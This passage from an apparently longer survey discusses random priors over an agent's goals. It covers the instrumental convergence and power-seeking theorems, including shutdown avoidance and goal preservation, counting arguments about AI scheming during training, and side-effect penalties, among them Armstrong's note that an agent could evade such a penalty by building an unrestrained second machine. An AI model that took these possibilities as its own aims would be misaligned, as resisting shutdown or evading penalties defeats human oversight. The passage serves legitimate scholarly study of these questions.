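A better approach is to group theories by the arguments that bear on them. Both versions of the promise theory depend on the claim that a person's word binds her, so a good argument against that claim would count against both. It makes sense to set a credence in the shared claim first and then divide it between the two accounts of why the claim is true. The welfare and priority theories share the claim that only benefits matter, but the priority theory also shares with the promise theory the claim that maximising total benefit can be wrong. The board therefore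 has to judge which shared claim has more support. Because that judgement is about the evidence, the families may well end up with different credences.

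## Random desires as a model of an agent whose goals are unknown

The hospital's board could compare the arguments behind its theories before setting its credences, but an observer who has to predict an agent with unknown goals may have no such arguments to compare. The probabilities the observer assigns to those goals describe only the observer's ignorance, since the agent itself may be quite certain of what it wants.

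Philosophers have studied this case because of an argument about advanced AI. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom defends two claims. The orthogonality thesis is that an intelligent agent could have any goal, even an odd one like making paperclips. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different goals will tend to use the same means, such as staying alive, keeping their goals unchanged, improving their own thinking, developing technology and acquiring resources. If both claims are true, an observer who didn't know a powerful AI's goals could still predict that it would compete with people for resources. Bostrom concludes that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of creating such a system.

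Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, tests this reasoning by drawing an agent's desires at random and working out which choices become more likely.

### Desires as numbers attached to worlds

Gallow represents an agent's desires as a function D that assigns a number to every world, where a world is a complete way things might turn out. The number is higher the better that world satisfies the agent. Each act A gives each world W a probability, P_A(W), and the agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility:

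EU(A) = Σ D(W) × P_A(W)

This has the same form as expected choiceworthiness, but Gallow's observer knows the probabilities and is unsure of the scores, the reverse of the hospital board's situation.

The desires count as "sampled randomly" if the observer's distribution over D meets three conditions:

1. D has the same expected value, μ, at every world.
2. D is as likely to exceed μ by any given amount as to fall short of it by that amount.
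3. Learning D at some worlds gives no information about D at the others.

Many distributions meet these conditions, so "random desires" doesn't yet specify a single prior. The numbers could follow a bell curve or be spread evenly between two limits, and they could vary widely at some worlds and hardly at all at others.

Gallow also has each world specify which act the agent performs. An agent that wants to calculate digits of π might dislike interrupting its work to seize resources, and a model that left out the interruption could not represent that dislike. Because each world includes the act, no world can result from two different acts, so the expected utilities of different acts are independent.

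### One-off choices

If two acts have different expected consequences, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. Replacing every D(W) with its mirror image, 2μ − D(W), reverses the agent's preference between the two acts, and the mirrored desires are exactly as probable as the originals. The desires that favour one act therefore have the same total probability as those that favour the other.

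An outsider who knew nothing about the board's values would thus give programmes A and B an even chance. A's acceptability index was also one half, but only by coincidence, since the index was calculated from particular scores and this result doesn't depend on scores.

With three or more acts, the chances can differ. Suppose D follows the same bell curve at every world, with standard deviation σ. Multiplying a random number by p multiplies its variance by p², and the variances of independent numbers add up. The variance of EU(A) is therefore σ² × Σ P_A(W)², and its standard deviation is

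σ × √(Σ P_A(W)²)

The square root is the length of the act's probability vector, which is the distance from the origin to the point whose coordinates are the act's probabilities. This length is 1 for an act that is certain to lead to one world and 1/2 for an act that spreads its probability evenly over four worlds.

A longer vector makes extreme expected utilities more likely, both high and low. For example, if one act has a certain result and two others each spread their probability evenly over four worlds, the certain act comes first about 40% of the time and last about 40% of the time, while each of the others comes first about 30% of the time. Gallow proves that, in general, an act is more likely to come first the less it leaves to chance.

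No act in such a decision can come first more than half the time, because it has to beat every rival and beats any particular one only half the time. There is also a lower limit. An act that has beaten some rivals probably has a high expected utility, so its chance of beating the next is at least one half. With n acts there are n − 1 rivals, and the chance of beating them all is at least

1/2^(n−1)

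That is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four. For ten acts, the limits are about 0.2% and 50%, which leaves room for a large bias.

It is hard to say which real actions the bias would favour. Gallow doubts that gathering resources or developing technology generally leaves less to chance. An agent that improves its own thinking may even leave more to chance, since it can't foresee what it will decide afterwards.

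The measure also depends on how the observer describes the worlds. If an act is certain to lead to one outcome, and the observer splits that outcome into four equally likely versions, the length of the act's vector falls from 1 to 1/2, although the act is the same. This makes no difference if the observer splits the outcomes of every act in the same way, because only the ratios between lengths matter. But an observer who knows one future in much more detail than another may split its outcomes more finely, which would change the ratios.

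### Decisions in several steps

Bostrom's thesis is mostly about actions that put an agent in a better position later, so one-off choices are a limited test of it. Gallow therefore also considers an agent that is offered a different prize each day. It can take the prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If there are five prizes and the agent's desire for each is drawn from the same distribution, it takes the first only if it likes that one best, so it waits four times out of five.

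If the distributions may differ between prizes, the three conditions guarantee only that the chance of waiting lies between 1/2 and 15/16. Waiting is still at least as likely as the alternative, so there is a bias towards acts that leave more choices open.

Decision theorists disagree about how rational agents should handle such sequences. A resolute agent chooses the best overall plan at the start and sticks to it, even if it would later prefer something else. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will prefer later and takes that prediction as given. In the prize example, both kinds of agent wait four times in five, although Gallow sees no reason to expect their biases to be the same size in general.

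The same reasoning gives some support to Bostrom's claim that agents will keep their goals. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and later choose between a and b, or change its desires so that it will choose a. It might also care whether its desires change, so there are three attainable worlds: it keeps its desires and gets a, keeps them and gets b, or changes them and gets a. If the values of these worlds have the same distribution, changing is best with probability 1/3, so the agent keeps its desires with probability 2/3.

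The exact probability that the agent keeps its desires depends on modelling choices. If the agent cares only about a and b, keeping its desires is strictly better half the time and makes no difference otherwise. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defines a "random agent" as one with a randomly generated utility function that chooses at random between options of equal expected utility. Such an agent would keep its desires three times in four.

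Both calculations assume that the agent judges a change in its desires by its current desires. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

A preference for keeping choices open is also different from a preference for survival. In another of Gallow's examples, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. With up to nine rounds, there are ten plans, and nine of them begin with roulette. If every plan were equally likely, the agent would risk its life at the start nine times in ten. The plans aren't quite equally likely, because roulette leaves more to chance, but the example shows that a bias towards having more choices can favour the more dangerous option.

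In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, better thinking, technology or resources. A reader of a draft objected that most agents with random desires would improve their technology early to gain more control over the world later. Gallow replied that such an agent is as likely to prefer any one complete plan as any other. More plans may begin with improving technology, which would make that choice more likely, but those plans may also leave more to chance, which would make it less likely. He didn't know which effect would be larger.

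The reader answered that an agent can be equally likely to prefer either of two complete plans and still be strongly biased towards one first step. If it is equally likely to prefer any of ten plans, and nine of them begin by improving technology, it will improve its technology nine times in ten. The point is correct, and it weakens the negative result. Gallow shows that random desires don't favour technology in every possible decision, but they might still favour it in most of the decisions a real agent would face. To settle that, he would need a probability distribution over decisions as well as desires, and he knows of no natural one.

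### Counting rearranged goals

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues use a different approach that doesn't require choosing a distribution. They model an agent that moves between states, each with a reward. The agent follows an optimal policy, a rule for acting that earns the highest total reward, with later rewards discounted.

Their method starts from any distribution over reward functions, rearranges which states receive which rewards in every possible way, and counts how many of the rearranged distributions favour each of two acts. One act "tends" to be optimal over another if at least as many of these distributions favour it, whatever the starting distribution.

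Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate the count with the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can choose between a cherry and an apple. Suppose a utility function assigns the values 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes. There are six ways to arrange them:

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best direction |
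|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

Going right is best in four of the six arrangements, because those four assign the highest value to a fruit. The share is the same for any three different values. With k fruits instead of two, it would be k/(k + 1).

The theorems extend this count to longer sequences. Suppose the possibilities open to the agent after one act include a relabelled copy of those open after another, and neither set can be reached in any other way. Then the act that leaves more possibilities open tends to be optimal. Models usually represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave, so optimal agents tend to avoid it.

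Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. In the notation of their definition, γ is the discount rate, R(s) the reward at the current state s, and V*(s) the total value of the best policy from there. The power of s is the average, over the distribution of reward functions, of

(1 − γ)/γ × (V*(s) − R(s))

If the agent's next move takes it to a state where it stays forever, this is the reward in that state. With rewards drawn independently and evenly between 0 and 1, a state that leads to one final outcome has a power of 1/2. With a choice of two outcomes the power is 2/3, and with a choice of three it is 3/4. But more power doesn't always make an act more likely to be optimal. Their appendix includes a case in which going to a state with a power of 3/4 is no more likely to be optimal than going to one with a power of 2/3.

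Real agents rarely find optimal policies, so Turner and Tadepalli replace optimality with a weaker condition. A decision procedure is retargetable if rearranging its parameters, such as the rewards used in training, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent starts with five possible actions, one of which is to move down. If it learns which action brings the most reward, the number of reward rearrangements that lead it to one of the other four actions is at least four times the number that lead it to move down. A program that always moves down can't be redirected, and rewards beyond the first room can't redirect a learning algorithm too weak to find its way out. Turner and Tadepalli therefore expect the tendency to grow as training methods improve.

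Counting arrangements does not require choosing a probability distribution, but making a prediction does. Four arrangements out of six give a probability of 2/3 only if the observer considers all six equally likely. This condition holds if rewards are independent and have the same distribution in every state, because rearranging them then leaves their joint distribution unchanged. But an observer who is 90% sure that Pac-Man values meeting the ghost most should assign only a 10% probability to his going right, which is consistent with the theorem.

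### Similar worlds and similar values

Several readers of Gallow's draft rejected the condition that desires at different worlds are independent. Worlds that share most of their features should usually have similar values. Under independence, learning how much an agent values a world gives no information about how much the agent values an otherwise identical world with one more grain of sand. One commenter suggested instead using a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at nearby points can be correlated.

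The mirror argument still gives even odds between two acts when desires are correlated, provided that mirroring leaves the whole distribution unchanged, as it does for a Gaussian process with the same mean everywhere. The other results are more sensitive to correlation.

The same discussion included an example of an agent that can make small changes to the world, or larger ones after improving its technology. In a simple version, a single number describes the world. The agent can move it up or down by 0.01, or first build a tool and then move it up or down by 0.1. Building the tool doesn't itself affect the agent's satisfaction. If its satisfaction with each of the four resulting worlds is drawn independently from the same distribution, it needs the tool to reach the best one half the time. If its satisfaction instead rises steadily in one direction, it always builds the tool, whichever direction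 that is.

Correlation can also weaken a bias. Suppose Pac-Man's values for the three outcomes follow bell curves, and r is the correlation between the cherry and the apple:

| Correlation between the two fruits | Chance that Pac-Man goes right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 0.8 | 57% |
| 1 | 50% |

A second fruit adds nothing to the choice if it is interchangeable with the first, and little if it is almost the same. The tool helps because it leads to worlds that differ more. An observer therefore needs a view about which differences between worlds an agent is likely to care about, and assuming independence is itself a strong view of that kind.

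### What the orthogonality thesis supports

Gallow bases the random prior on the orthogonality thesis. If intelligence gives no information about an agent's desires, he argues, then an observer who knows only that the agent is intelligent shouldn't favour some desires over others. People who create an intelligent agent without designing its desires should regard themselves as sampling those desires at random from all possible ones.

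This goes further than the thesis, which implies that an intelligent agent could want anything, not that all wants are equally probable. Similarly, a person could have any surname, but Smith is more common than most. Moving from possible to equally probable relies on the principle of indifference again, so the result depends on how one divides the possibilities. The observer also usually knows more about the agent than that it is intelligent, for example that somebody built it for some purpose and by some method.

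Gallow concedes that training an agent for a task may make it more likely to want to perform that task, but he sets the point aside. In the discussion of his draft, he said that, to be charitable to Bostrom's thesis, he had chosen the most natural distribution he could think of, and he asked critics which one they would use instead.

On that reading, the random prior has a narrower justification. If someone claims that catastrophe follows from ignorance of an agent's goals alone, it is fair to model that ignorance with as even a prior as possible and check whether the conclusion follows. This test can work even if no real agent has random desires. But it counts only against arguments that rely on ignorance, and has little bearing on the argument that AI systems will have dangerous goals because of how developers train them.

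One commenter on the draft took the objection further and called the idea of a randomly selected goal arbitrary at best and incoherent at worst. On this view, the only non-arbitrary distribution over goals is the one the actual training procedure produces.

### Giving simple goals more weight

An observer who thinks independence is too chaotic might favour simple goals, just as the board could favour simple theories. The observer might then halve a goal's probability for each extra symbol needed to state it.

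Power-seeking could be more likely if an agent's goal adds up rewards for the states it visits than if its desires are independent. In an environment with three states, such a goal needs only three numbers, while a goal that values each entire history separately needs one for each of the 3^10, or 59,049, possible histories of ten steps. Goals that add up rewards often favour staying active and gaining control, because the agent can collect the same reward repeatedly. But any behaviour is optimal under some history-based goal, such as one that gives the exact history containing that behaviour a value of 1 and every other history a value of 0.

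But a simplicity prior can also favor shutdown, since "switch yourself off" is a short instruction. Suppose this goal takes 10 symbols, and 100 goals that require staying on take 20 symbols each. If these are the only candidates, the shutdown goal is 1,024 times as probable as each of the others, and its probability is about 91%. If the others take 12 symbols each, it is only four times as probable as each of them, and its probability falls to about 4%. A uniform prior over the goals would give it about 1%.

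These lengths depend on the language chosen to measure them. A more promising defence is that the process that produces the agent may itself favour simple goals. For instance, neural networks may learn some patterns more easily than others. The relevant measure would then be how easily the network learns a goal, which may have little to do with how briefly a person can describe it. The prior would rest on evidence about neural networks rather than on a general preference for simplicity.

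### What the theorems leave out

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that results like those of Turner and colleagues are too weak to support predictions of catastrophe. He distinguishes three claims that people often conflate: that power would help agents achieve many goals, that agents are likely to pursue power, and that they are likely to pursue so much of it that success would permanently disempower humanity. He points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

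He objects that the theorems mainly support a claim about avoiding shutdown. That claim explains why people might not be able to stop an agent that is already trying to disempower them, but it isn't a reason to think that an agent would try. Power, as Turner and colleagues define it, is also just a good position from which to achieve one's goals, so an agent that wanted to save whales or benefit humanity would seek it too.

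His next objection replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. The agent can do things like count sheep there, but it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. In the Pac-Man case, if eight dreams replaced the ghost, a dream would have the highest value in eight out of ten rearrangements. Developers could then make an agent safe by adding dreams.

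Nobody should expect this to work, because a capable agent would see that the dreams are nearly the same and value them about equally. Thorstad argues that the number of states is therefore not good evidence about what the agent would do. A defender of the theorems can reply that futures in which the agent stays active differ more from one another than dreams do. That is plausible, but it adds an assumption about which differences matter to the agent, and the theorems were attractive because they seemed to need no such assumption.

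Thorstad also questions why rearranged goals should be relevant to an agent that doesn't have them. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. With blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 added, the four values can be arranged in 24 ways, and helping comes first in only six. This doesn't make him any luckier to be kind, because his genes and upbringing did not assign these values at random.

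The example works well against reading the count as a probability, but it is less convincing as a reason for optimism about AI. Thorstad expects a superintelligent agent with imperfect but reasonable training to learn that disempowering humanity would be wrong. He notes that when he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused for the right moral reasons. Such answers show that a model can recognise what people value, but they are weaker evidence than its behaviour would be about whether its goals match those values.

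### Possible goals and trained goals

Similar reasoning appears in arguments about scheming, where an AI system behaves well during training while planning to gain power later. *counting arguments in ai safety* gives the general form: a space contains many more Xs than Ys, so without a strong reason to expect a Y, an X is much more likely. Joe Carlsmith's report on scheming discusses one such argument. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal and still perform well in training, because performing well would help it gain power, while a model that doesn't scheme would need much more specific goals.

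Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject the argument because the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalise beyond their training data. Suppose a network must label 1,024 possible inputs as 0 or 1 and trains on 1,000 of them. Only one of the 2^24 (about 17 million) ways to label the other 24 is entirely correct. If all were equally likely, the network would get about half of the 24 right. Trained networks often do much better, because training favours some functions over others.

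Carlsmith distinguishes this strict counting argument, which spreads probability evenly over goals, from a "hazy" one. The hazy version is only that training seems able to produce a schemer in many ways, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until somebody explains why training would avoid it. He welcomed the criticism and said he considers empirical work the most promising source of evidence about scheming.

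The hazy argument doesn't require a uniform prior, but it doesn't yield a definite probability either. The comparison with generalisation is also limited. Engineers spent decades finding methods that generalise well, and they could check the results on new data. A schemer would try to pass such checks, so good results would be weaker evidence that training had avoided scheming.

A calculation shows what the count can contribute. Suppose 100 goals are consistent with everything developers observed in training, and 99 of them would make an agent scheme. If training is r times as likely to produce the harmless goal as any one of the others, the probability of a schemer is

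99/(99 + r)

This is 99% if r is 1, and about 9% if r is 1,000. The two outcomes are equally likely when r is 99, so the count determines how strongly training must favour the harmless goal to make scheming less likely. Whether training favours it that strongly, or favours the others instead, depends on the training method.

Experiments with small systems suggest that trained goals can be wrong without being random. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It also acquired the goal of collecting keys, and when keys were plentiful it gathered them and ignored the chests. Collecting keys is one of a vast number of possible goals, so an observer who sampled goals at random would almost never have predicted it, but someone who knew that the agent had needed a key for every chest in training might have guessed it at once.

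## Random weights in an agent that plans for several goals

Unlike an observer, who has to guess what an agent wants, a designer picks the agent's goals and their weights. If the designer has no good reason to prefer one set of weights, they may draw the weights at random or weight the goals equally.

Suppose the hospital buys robots to carry medicines between wards. It wants them to deliver quickly and to stay out of a crowded lobby. It has three plans for them:

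| Plan | Speed | Quiet lobby |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10 | 0 |
| Mixed | 6 | 6 |
| Detour | 0 | 10 |

### Planning with several rewards

Researchers usually model such an agent with a Markov decision process, the kind of model behind the theorems about power-seeking, in which an agent follows a policy and earns rewards as it moves between states. In the multi-objective version, each move earns a separate reward for every goal, so the value of a policy is a list of numbers:

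V = E[r1 + γ × r2 + γ² × r3 + …]

Here E is the average over what might happen, each r is the list of rewards from one step, and γ is a discount factor below 1. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every goal and better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates form the Pareto front.

All three of the robots' plans are on the Pareto front. To rank them, the hospital needs a scalarization function, which turns a list of values into one number. The most common one is the weighted sum. If w is the weight on speed, the plans' totals are 10w, 6 and 10(1 − w).

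Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has proposed that maximising a single reward signal can express everything people mean by goals. If so, designers could always combine the goals at the start and use ordinary planning methods. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, describe three situations in which this is impossible, impractical or unwise:

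- **Unknown weights.** A transport system trades travel time against pollution, and the price of pollution credits changes daily. Planners may be unable to compute a new plan every day, but they can compute in advance a set of policies that includes the best one for every price.
- **Decision support.** Nobody can state the weights, perhaps because a faster train line would spoil a beautiful view or because a committee disagrees. The planning method discards policies that no weights would favour, and people choose from the rest.
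- **Known weights.** The designer knows the weights, but the scalarization function isn't a weighted sum. Standard methods add up rewards step by step, and they may fail when the objective can't be split up that way.

In the first two situations, someone chooses a plan after the computer has finished. A random or even spread of weights is tempting when the robots have to start work before anyone has supplied them.

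### Drawing one weight or averaging over all of them

The robots could draw w uniformly between 0 and 1 and follow the best plan for that weight. The direct plan scores highest when w is above 0.6 and the detour when w is below 0.4, so the robots would choose the mixed plan in 20% of draws. If they instead average each plan's total over all the weights, the direct plan and the detour get 5 each and the mixed plan gets 6, so they choose the mixed plan every time.

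If the hospital considers every weight equally likely, the robots should average over the weights instead of drawing one. A drawn weight has no connection to the right one, so robots that draw earn an expected 5 points in 80% of cases and 6 in the rest, or 5.2 overall. As with credences, only the mean of the distribution matters when the agent maximises a weighted sum and learns nothing before it acts. The robots could therefore set w to one half instead of averaging.

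### When the whole distribution matters

The mean isn't enough if the hospital will learn the weight before the robots commit themselves. Suppose a survey of staff and visitors will settle w. The robots can then follow the best plan for that weight, which is worth

E[max(10w, 6, 10(1 − w))] = 3.2 + 1.2 + 3.2 = 7.6

where the three terms come from low, middle and high weights. The survey adds 1.6 points to the 6 that the mixed plan earns without it.

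A plan can also keep options open. Suppose the robots must set off before the survey is finished, but can wait in a corridor that leads to both the direct route and the detour. Waiting loses them c points, and choosing the better route afterwards earns 7.5 on average. They should wait if c is below 1.5. A robot that replaced the distribution with its mean would value each route at 5 and reject the corridor even if c were zero.

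The spread of the weights also matters. If they came from a Dirichlet distribution with alpha equal to 10, their mean would still be one half, but the corridor would be worth only about 5.9 before its cost. The mixed plan would then be better.

The whole distribution can also matter when the objective isn't a weighted sum. Suppose the hospital multiplies the scores, so a plan scoring x on speed and y on the lobby totals x^w × y^(1 − w). A plan scoring 9 and 4 gets 6 when w is one half, but its average total over all weights is about 6.17. A plan scoring 6.1 on both goals gets 6.1 whatever the weight. The hospital would therefore choose the second plan if it used the mean weight, but the first if it averaged the totals.

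With such an objective, the hospital must also decide whether to apply it to each day's results or to long-run averages. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this choice with commuters who can take a fast, expensive taxi or a slow, cheap train. A commuter with a monthly budget can apply her objective to average costs and times, but one who must never be late has to apply it to every journey.

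Suppose the robots' mixed plan scored only 4 on each goal, and the hospital cared about whichever goal did worse. Tossing a coin each day between the direct plan and the detour would average 5 on both goals. The coin toss would beat the mixed plan by 5 to 4 if the hospital judged those averages, but it would score zero every day if the hospital judged each day separately. Roijers and colleagues note that a random policy can be best when this kind of objective is applied to averages. But here the coin toss divides the days between two goals, and the hospital would have reason to use it even if it had no doubt about its objective.

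### Covering the range of trade-offs

When users will choose a plan later, the designer wants a small set of plans that differ in useful ways. Rădulescu and colleagues call a set of plans, or policies, a coverage set if it includes a best one for every objective the user might have. A common way to approximate a coverage set is to sample weights on the goals evenly and compute the best plan for each sample. The weights are only a search tool, so they don't need to represent anyone's beliefs, and the designer can judge them by the plans the search produces.

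By that standard, sampling weights at even intervals often does badly. Planning with ten evenly spaced weights from 0.05 to 0.95 would produce the direct plan four times, the detour four times and the mixed plan twice, so ten computations would yield three different plans.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Statistically Distinct Plans for Multi-Objective Task Assignment*, study this problem for fleets of delivery robots that must balance speed against traffic in places where people don't want robots. In one example, a single robot has four plans, whose costs on three objectives are (0, 5, 2), (5, 0, 2), (10, 10, 1) and (6, 6, 1.1). No plan dominates another, but the fourth has the lowest weighted cost for only about 2.6% of evenly drawn weights, so ten draws would miss it about 77% of the time.

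Their algorithm chooses each new weight by looking at the plans it has already found:

1. Compute the best plan for each objective alone.
2. Find the pair of neighbouring weight lists whose plans differ most in average cost, and try the weights halfway between them.
3. Keep the new plan only if a statistical test can distinguish its costs from those of the plans already in the set. Deliveries arrive at random, so each plan's costs vary from day to day.
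4. If the halfway point gives a plan found before, lower the priority of that gap. Repeat until the computing budget runs out.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that the algorithm finds every plan that is best for some region of weights, provided the statistical test is switched off and the budget is large enough.

They also tested their algorithm in simulations. In one with two objectives and a budget of ten weights, a measure of the largest gap between plans was 0.25 for the algorithm and 0.37 for the same number of evenly spaced weights. The average probability of confusing two plans in a statistical test was 0.05 for the algorithm and 0.28 for even spacing. With three objectives and a budget of 30 weights, the gap measure was 0.24 for the algorithm and 0.32 for even spacing.

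But the adaptive algorithm often stopped before using its whole budget. When the method that sampled weights evenly could use the whole budget, it left smaller gaps than the adaptive algorithm with two goals and budgets of 10 or 15, although many of its plans were near duplicates. With three goals, the adaptive algorithm still left smaller gaps at the larger budgets. The case for choosing weights adaptively is therefore strongest when there are several goals and each computation is demanding.

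Neither method can find every reasonable compromise. If the mixed plan scores 4 on each goal, nothing dominates it, but its weighted total is always 4 and the better of the other two plans always totals at least 5, so no weighted sum selects it. Wilde and Alonso-Mora acknowledge this limitation and suggest using a weighted maximum of the costs instead, although existing solvers for their problem can't optimise one.

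*Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments* (Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu, 2024) uses random weights when a person's preferences are incomplete. In its example, Bob has a robot bee that pollinates his garden. He most wants it to pollinate tulips first and then another flower. He ranks two outcomes below that, without comparing them with each other: pollinating two kinds of flower but not tulips first, and pollinating only tulips. He ranks everything else last.

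The planner turns this ranking into several objectives, each of which is the probability of ending in some set of outcomes. Rahmani and colleagues drew 1,000 random weight lists for each of three ways of making this conversion, and none of the resulting policies dominated another. This result is a useful check on the program but little evidence for random weights in particular, since any policy that maximises a positively weighted sum of the objectives is undominated.

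With equal weights, the bee ended with only tulips about 70% of the time and with two flowers in the other order about 5% of the time when its movements were reliable. When its movements went astray 30% of the time, it ended with only tulips 12% of the time and with the two flowers 82% of the time. Bob's preferences were the same in both cases. Equal weights made the planner treat him as indifferent between two outcomes he had declined to compare, so it chose whichever was easier to reach.

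Equal weights also meant something different in each of the three constructions. If the best outcome is worth 1 and the worst 0, equal weights make the two middle outcomes worth 1/3 in one construction, 1/2 in another and 2/3 in the third. A designer should therefore work out what equal weights imply for individual outcomes before calling them neutral.

### Protecting the ability to pursue other goals

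Designers have also used random goals as a safeguard. A robot rewarded only for speed may damage things its reward leaves out, and nobody can list everything it ought to leave alone. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2020) penalises an agent for changing its ability to achieve a set of auxiliary goals, which the designer can draw at random.

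Let Qi(s, a) be the most reward the agent could collect on auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s, and let Qi(s, ∅) be the most it could collect after doing nothing for one step. The agent then maximises

R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qi(s, a) − Qi(s, ∅)| / Σ Qi(s, ∅)

where R is its main reward and λ sets how cautious it is.

Suppose a robot has three auxiliary goals on which it could earn 10, 8 and 6 points after doing nothing. If it forces its way through a door, the door will jam and these totals will fall to 4, 8 and 3. The changes add up to 9, which is 0.375 of the original total of 24. If λ is 2, the penalty for forcing the door is 0.75 points. Taking a master key that raised the first total from 10 to 16 would bring a penalty of 0.5, because the formula counts gains as well as losses. The penalty therefore also discourages the power-seeking that theorems about random rewards describe.

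In small grid worlds, agents with this penalty completed their tasks without side effects such as pushing a box irretrievably into a corner. Random auxiliary goals were enough, even though they contained no information about what the designers wanted, because a jammed door or a stuck box interferes with many goals. If a side effect matters to one random goal in ten, the chance that it affects none of thirty independent goals is about 4%. But a robot whose random goals concern only the positions of objects would receive no penalty for reading a patient's notes.

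*Avoiding Side Effects by Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau, Ngo and colleagues, 2020) proposes rewarding an agent for remaining able to do a randomly drawn future task after it finishes its current one. In its simplest form, this reward also encourages the agent to interfere with other people. If a diner is about to eat a dish of sushi from a conveyor belt, the agent gains reward by taking the dish away, because a future task might require it.

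They solve this by comparing the agent's situation with the one that would have resulted from a default policy, such as doing nothing. When actions have certain results, a future task is worth

γ^max(n, m)

where n is the number of steps the agent would need for the task, m is the number it would have needed under the default, and γ is the discount factor. Under the default, the diner eats the sushi, so m is infinite and saving the dish earns nothing. Making a task easier than it would have been also earns nothing, whereas attainable utility preservation charges for it. In grid-world tests, this method avoided interference and prevented side effects more effectively than a penalty on irreversible actions.

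*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) later tested attainable utility preservation in larger settings, using randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which a careless move can destroy patterns of living cells. A single random auxiliary goal was enough for agents to complete their tasks while avoiding many side effects. The researchers defined that goal on a neural network's compressed description of the scene, so the goal was random only within the features the network had learned.

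*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) then offered a firmer justification for random goals. It considers an agent that has an imperfect objective now and will learn the true one later. The agent's best policy balances pursuing the imperfect objective against staying able to pursue whichever objective turns out to be the true one. The same reasoning favoured waiting in the corridor. This justification also makes the designer's task harder, because the random goals now represent a real prior over what people will want, and a uniform distribution over every arrangement of boxes is a poor guess at that.

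Another objection is that both methods measure only the agent's own abilities. AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong pointed out that an agent with such a penalty could build a second machine to pursue its main goal without restraint while keeping the agent's own abilities unchanged. Adding more auxiliary goals wouldn't help, because the agent's score on each would stay the same.

### A starting prior for learning from behaviour

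An agent can also start with a random prior over weights and learn the right ones by watching people. In Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir proposed in 2007, the agent works out how probable a person's behaviour would be under each of many possible rewards, then updates its prior by Bayes' rule. Designers with no relevant information often start from a uniform prior.

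Suppose the robots watch the head nurse choose among the three plans, and she always picks the direct one. If she always chooses what is best by her own weights, w must be above 0.6. The robots' average for w then becomes 0.8 if they started from a uniform prior, and about 0.66 if they started from a Dirichlet distribution with alpha equal to 10. Watching her make the same choice a hundred more times changes neither average.

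Now someone proposes a new plan that scores 7.5 on both goals. The direct plan is better only if w is above 0.75, so the robots with the uniform prior stay with it and the others switch. The nurse's past behaviour can't show which plan is better, so each robot's choice depends on its starting prior. The robots could find out by asking her to choose between the two plans.

That remedy works only if she chooses well. *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) shows that if the learner doesn't assume this, many combinations of a reward and a way of choosing fit the same behaviour. The nurse may value speed and choose well, value a quiet lobby and consistently choose the worst plan for it, or care about neither and follow a habit.

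All three explanations predict her behaviour perfectly, so Bayes' rule leaves their probabilities unchanged. With equal priors and equally strong preferences, the first explanation favours the direct plan as much as the second counts against it. Watching more of her choices would not help the robots decide which plan to follow.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out absurd ones. The explanation on which a person does everything wrong is almost as short as the one on which she does everything right, since it only reverses two signs. A realistic account, with sensible values and particular human errors, is likely to be longer than either. So the learner needs assumptions about how people make mistakes, which it can't get from behaviour alone. Assuming that people choose fairly well may still be good enough for reward learning to work on many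 tasks in practice.

Developers of large language models now train reward models on people's choices between pairs of answers, using the same kind of formula that analysts use in choice experiments. Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026) use this approach in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems* to infer the preferences of language models themselves. They told the models to act as patients, physicians or operations staff and to choose between pairs of arrangements for an emergency department that differed in waiting time and in the weekly opening hours of a minor injuries unit.

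The models' choices depended largely on which arrangement they saw first. Boresta and colleagues therefore added a term for the order of presentation:

probability of choosing the first option = 1/(1 + e^−(b + s × lead))

Here s again measures how strongly choices respond to the first option's lead, and b is the model's bias towards the first option. They found evidence that waiting times and opening hours improved predictions beyond presentation order alone for only two of the six combinations of model and role. An analyst who left out b could have mistaken a habit of picking the first option for a preference about waiting times. No one had checked the models against real patients or staff, so even the better estimates describe only the models.

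### Planning under several moral theories without a weighted sum

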